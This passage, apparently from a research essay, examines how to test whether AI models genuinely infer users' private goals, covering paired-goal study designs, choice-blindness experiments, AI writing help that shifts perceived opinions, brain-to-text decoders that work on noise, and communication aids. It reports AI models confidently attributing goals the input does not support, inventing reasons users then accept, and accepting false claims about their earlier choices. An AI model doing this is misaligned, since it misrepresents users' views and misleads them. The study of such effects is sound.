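Researchers can get that record by assigning the intent themselves. They give each participant a private goal, the participant writes to the model, and the model states the goal. Let T be the private goal, P everything the participant writes or does, and S the model's own knowledge plus the description of the task. Information about the goal can reach the account R only through P, so

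I(R;T|S) ≤ I(P;T|S)

The strict tests of verbalizers include the target's text in S. Doing the same here would leave nothing to measure, because the model receives only the participant's words and actions.

Suppose two participants have different goals but write exactly the same words. P then contains no information about which goal is whose, so no model can reliably be right about both. The model should answer that the request fits either goal, or ask which one is meant. Much like blank trials, these pairs show how often a model names a specific goal when the words don't determine one. The researcher can then add behaviour that differs between the two participants and check whether the model's account changes to match.

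In the table, two people ask a model to shorten an email. One wants it to be quicker to read, and the other wants to remove a paragraph about salary without drawing attention to it.

| What the model sees | Private goal | A reporting model answers | An authoring model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | Quicker to read | Unclear, or asks | Quicker to read |
| The request | Lose the salary paragraph | Unclear, or asks | Quicker to read |
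| The request, after the user has twice deleted and restored the salary paragraph | Lose the salary paragraph | Lose the salary paragraph | Quicker to read |

Each answer needs two scores, one against the user's real goal and one against the goal most people would assume. Researchers can find the assumed goal by showing outsiders the request and asking them to guess what the user wants. If 80 percent of people who send a given request want something quicker to read, a model that always reports that goal will be right 80 percent of the time in ordinary use and may seem perceptive. If researchers assign an unusual goal to half the participants, the model's accuracy drops to 50 percent, and every error matches the assumed goal.

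A guess that is right 80 percent of the time is still useful, but it isn't knowledge of this particular user, and it fails people whose wishes are unusual. Participants may pursue assigned goals less naturally than their own. Asking them to write down their real goal beforehand avoids this problem, but like the stocking shoppers, they may be wrong about it.

### Studies that come close

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), language models tried to name goals that a human had withheld from a robot. In one problem, the robot was told to put block 5 on block 1, but the human also wanted block 3 on block 4 and block 2 held. In one set of problems, the strongest model, Qwen, named 75 percent of the hidden goals, and 88 percent of all goals when those the robot already had were included. An answer counted as fully correct only if it contained every goal and nothing extra, so models that found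 most of the goals still often failed.

Planning problems allow only certain kinds of goal, so a model could identify some of a person's hidden goals by guessing what such problems usually require. Scoring each answer against the hidden goals of a different person with the same problem would show how many goals the model could get right by guessing this way.

*Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) compares how well models and people work out the goal behind an indirect instruction. With its best prompt, GPT-4o scored about 6 percent above the human participants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result doesn't show where the model's answers came from, because people and models would also tie if both relied on the same assumptions about what speakers usually want.

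*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) trained classifiers on models' activations to detect whether a message called for recognition or evaluation when the writer hadn't said which. One message was "six months sober today, wanted to tell someone". The classifiers scored between 0.87 and 0.95 across six models, compared with 0.65 for a baseline that used only which words appeared. The researchers also varied warmth separately from intent and found that the classifiers mostly followed intent, though less cleanly in one Llama model.

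So the models represent something like intent without producing an account of it. But the correct label for a message is the one a sensible reader would give it. Someone who announces six months of sobriety might privately want advice about the next six months, but a classifier trained on these labels would count that person as wanting recognition.

Simulated users solve the labelling problem because their private goals are stored in a file. In the test environment of *AURA* (2026), a simulated person's location and actions are public, but their emotional state and unspoken goal are available only through special queries. An assistant that first inferred the user's intent scored 0.804 on 100 requests, 0.071 higher than the same system without that step. On a set of 25 requests, it scored 0.803, compared with 0.851 for a version that always received the private information. The comparison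 is useful, but looking up an unspoken goal is much easier than inferring it, and an assistant can't look up a real user's unspoken goal.

*π-Bench* (2026) tracks each hidden intent through a conversation with a simulated user. An intent is "completed" if the assistant satisfies it unprompted, "inferred" if the assistant asks a question aimed at it, and "provided" if the user has to volunteer it. Crediting questions is sensible because asking is often the right response to an ambiguous request. But an assistant can earn "completed" by doing what most users would want, so the label doesn't distinguish understanding this user from following a general habit.

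All of these designs give each request or problem one correct intent. They would become authorship tests if they also paired identical wording with different private goals and counted how many wrong answers match the commonly assumed goal, but none appears to do either.

### Why a user's "yes" is weak evidence

An alternative is to ask the user whether the account is right. This works only if people reject plausible accounts that aren't theirs, and experiments on choice blindness suggest that people often accept them.

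In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time on only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 percent. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27 percent of the swaps.

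The explanations were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, so they can't have described the original decision. Others fit only the chosen face, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped-in photograph looked solemn. So people who hadn't noticed the swap still retained some trace of their first choice.

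Few people care much which of two strangers is more attractive, so the result may not carry over to requests that matter to the user. Wu (2026) ran a similar experiment with AI responses in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people compared pairs of responses and explained their preferences, but on four trials each, the page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to report 91 percent of these swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Wu also cites work on moral and political attitudes in which people detected between a third and a half of the swaps, so stronger views offer only limited protection.

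A user's confirmation is evidence that an account is right only to the extent that users accept right accounts more often than wrong ones. Suppose a model's account is right half the time, and users say yes to 95 percent of right accounts and 60 percent of plausible wrong ones. After a yes, the chance that the account is right is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or 61 percent. If users accepted wrong accounts as often as Wu's participants missed the swaps, the chance would be 51 percent, though this figure is only an illustration because missing a swap isn't the same as confirming a summary. Researchers could measure how often users accept wrong accounts by recording each user's goal first and then showing some users a false but plausible version of it.

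Using language models as simulated users doesn't avoid the problem. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine of them each accepted this false claim at most 1.5 percent of the time when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When Wu removed the reasoning and left only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent.

The best evidence on real accounts of what people think comes from *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of these inputs, which participants could edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23 percent of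 the time, and preferred it to their own paragraph 63 percent of the time. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better.

About 10,000 readers, who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI, rated the same writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident in the AI versions, on scales from 0 to 100. The writers had said they would dislike seeming more extreme. In a follow-up study, warning people about such effects changed neither how often they edited nor which version they preferred.

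The model probably put some writers' real views better than they could. But it wrote one group of paragraphs from only the proposal and a number between 0 and 100, so it had to make up every reason in them. Writers still left most of these paragraphs unedited and usually preferred them to their own. Across the 20 scales, readers' impressions shifted by an average of 10.5 points for these paragraphs, compared with 4.8 when the model rewrote the writer's full text. The model changed the result more when the writer supplied less, as one would expect if it was making up what was missing.

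The AI paragraphs also made different writers seem more alike on 22 of 29 measures. Content invented by the AI would have this effect because it comes from the same source for every user, but better grammar and clearer structure would have some of the same effect.

It is less certain whether suggestions also change what people later say they think. *Reactive Writers* (2026) quotes a participant who recognised that a text written with AI had moved away from their original position, but was comfortable with this because they could have rejected the suggestions. The paper notes that people could choose which suggestions to accept but not which ideas they saw. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), AI suggestions moved people's wording, structure and sentiment closer to the suggested text, but the effect on overall meaning wasn't consistently significant.

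Asking users afterwards whose idea something was doesn't help much. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that any AI involvement made people worse at remembering which ideas and passages were their own. The effect was strongest when one party had supplied the idea and the other had developed it, as happens when a user makes a vague request and a model fills in the intent.

### Brain decoders that work without a brain

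A brain-to-text decoder produces words from recordings that are usually weak and noisy, so many systems use a language model to complete the text. Fluent output may therefore come from the language model rather than the recording. Researchers can check for this more easily than they can with a user's goal, because they can replace the recording and leave the rest of the system unchanged. *Brain-to-text*, an early study with electrodes on the surface of the brain, included such a check. It shifted the training recordings by half their length, so that the brain activity no longer matched the words, and measured what the dictionary and language model could produce on their own.

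Much of the later work with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, lacked such a control. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, added it to a well-known decoder designed to recover sentences people had read. They trained versions on real EEG or on random numbers, and tested each version on both. Testing an EEG-trained decoder on random numbers is a blank trial, while training and testing on random numbers gives a no-access baseline.

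The real EEG recordings made almost no difference. With the language model BART, the score for words shared with the true sentence was 13.7 when the decoder used EEG throughout and 14.2 when it used only random numbers. Earlier studies had reported scores near 40 because they used teacher forcing, which gives the decoder the correct previous words before it predicts the next one. With teacher forcing, the scores were 39.3 for EEG and 39.7 for random numbers. Without it, the decoder turned a lukewarm film review into "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946."

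Newer systems have since failed the same control. Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *The Capacity of Thought*, connected a Llama model to functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. The model picked the right next word from 100 candidates 43 percent of the time, but it did equally well when they set the brain data to zero. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, tested eight decoders on the usual EEG dataset and couldn't distinguish the decoders' scores on real recordings from their scores on noise.

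Zhang and colleagues blame the dataset, because EEG varies from day to day and each person read each sentence only once. They recorded people silently recalling the same sentences many times, and measured how well the decoder's output correlated with a numerical representation of the sentence's meaning. For the BART decoder, the correlation was 14.9 percent with EEG and 6.0 percent with noise, and the other decoders showed similar gaps. But for all eight decoders, the noise scores match those on the old dataset to two decimal places, which is very unlikely if the team ran the control separately on the new sentences. The measure also doesn't require the decoder to write anything, and because the sentences repeat, it may only have to recognise a familiar one.

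Some designers now try to build decoders that stop producing fluent sentences when there is no signal. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier decoder, GLIM, produced fluent sentences from pure noise, while the paper's own decoder, SemKey, produced gibberish. Gibberish warns the user better than an invented sentence does. But this test shows only that SemKey needs input resembling EEG, not that its sentences come from the EEG's content. Testing it on real EEG from a different sentence would be a stricter control.

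SemKey's other result is more informative. Its text was closer to the true sentence than to any of 23 others 16.2 percent of the time, compared with 10.7 percent for GLIM and 4.2 percent for guessing. This score could still reflect only coarse information. The sentences came from film reviews and biographies, and a decoder that could only distinguish the two types would score about 8 percent. Since people read the two types in separate tasks, the EEG might even reflect the task rather than the content.

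The length of the noise matters as well. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. Noise as long as the original recordings reached 66.3 percent accuracy, because length alone helped identify the sentence. When recordings were cut to a fixed length, accuracy on noise fell to near chance. With real MEG, the decoder still picked the right three seconds of speech from 1,464 candidates 44 percent of the time, so the recordings do contain information about what a person heard.

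*Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) reports a similar leak in an influential MEG decoder. The decoder processes a three-second window for each word of a sentence, and the overlaps between neighbouring windows reveal how long each word lasted. It scored 22.3 percent on real MEG, 22.0 percent on an artificial signal with the same overlaps, and 5.8 percent on separate noise for each window. A researcher who had compared real MEG only with the separate noise would have concluded that the decoder was reading the brain very well.

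They then built a decoder that decodes each word separately, and used a language model to turn its guesses into sentences. The table shows the percentage of words it got wrong with five recordings of each word.

| Input | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73.8 |
| Brain recordings alone | 74.3 |
| Noise and language model | 97.1 |
| Recordings shuffled between words, and language model | 88.3 |
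| Correct recordings and language model | 36.6 |

Noise is an easier baseline to beat than the language model alone, because it pulls the model away from sensible guesses. Adding the recordings halved the error rate of the language model alone, which is strong evidence that they contributed. But the system chose from 92 words and knew when each word began. The participant had heard the words in audiobooks and other audio, and the researchers assembled them into sentences that a patient might say, so nobody had meant or even heard those sentences.

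The results also depended heavily on which sentences the language model treated as likely. The error rate was 55.2 percent with a general prompt and 36.6 percent with a prompt explaining that the sentences were patients' requests. That context helps when a patient wants water, but it would make errors more likely when a patient wants to say something unexpected, so a fair test would include such messages.

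Scores without a matched control are hard to interpret. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compares three MEG decoders on a measure of similarity in meaning. The decoders scored 0.830, 0.828 and 0.820 with real recordings, and 0.819, 0.825 and 0.794 with noise. The decoder with the lowest score on real recordings improved the most over its score on noise. *Simulated transcranial ultrasound of human language cortex* (2026) avoids this confusion by comparing a decoder's text with 4,000 texts that the same language model wrote without brain data, and counting how many come as close to what the person heard. A published MRI decoder scored 4.6 to 5.7 bits for a typical 20 seconds of speech, which implies that only around 30 to 60 of the 4,000 texts did as well.

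Most of these decoders recover what people read or heard, not what they wanted to say. The closest to a test of private goals is an experiment Yang and colleagues describe, in which people silently told themselves one-minute stories in an MRI scanner. The researchers compared the decoded text with the participants' separately recorded retellings and checked whether it matched the right story. There were only five stories, so decoding the general topic could have been enough to produce a match.

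### Communication aids that finish the sentence

Communication aids for people without speech now use language models to expand a few words or selections into full sentences. Unlike in facilitated communication and the letterboard methods, the user makes each selection, and software can log it. The selections limit how much of the message can come from the user. Choosing one of four suggestions conveys at most two bits, so three such choices convey at most six, enough to pick one message out of 64. Those choices explain how the chosen message differs from the other 63, but anything all 64 share came from the model or the earlier conversation. Typing letters or rejecting every suggestion conveys more, but takes effort that the aid is supposed to save.

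*I, Robot?* (2025), a researcher's account of using an aid personalised with their own past communication, cites earlier interviews in which users worried about seeming lazy or inauthentic. Some were uncomfortable when AI responses blurred the line between their own voice and the system's.

Personalisation may ease that discomfort but make authorship harder to judge. A model trained on someone's messages can reproduce their jokes, opinions and phrasing, so a family member who recognises the style learns little about who chose the content. Biklen cited unusual spellings and phrases as evidence that facilitated messages were genuine, but they would be even weaker evidence of authorship with a personalised model.

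A message-passing test would work better. Someone could show the user where a nurse has put their glasses, without giving the aid this information, and then ask where the glasses are. Running the aid again with random selections would show how often it produces the right answer, or any confident answer, without the user's input. For a decision about medical treatment, the aid could present the decision and its opposite in equally natural words, then swap their order to test whether the user still picks the same one.
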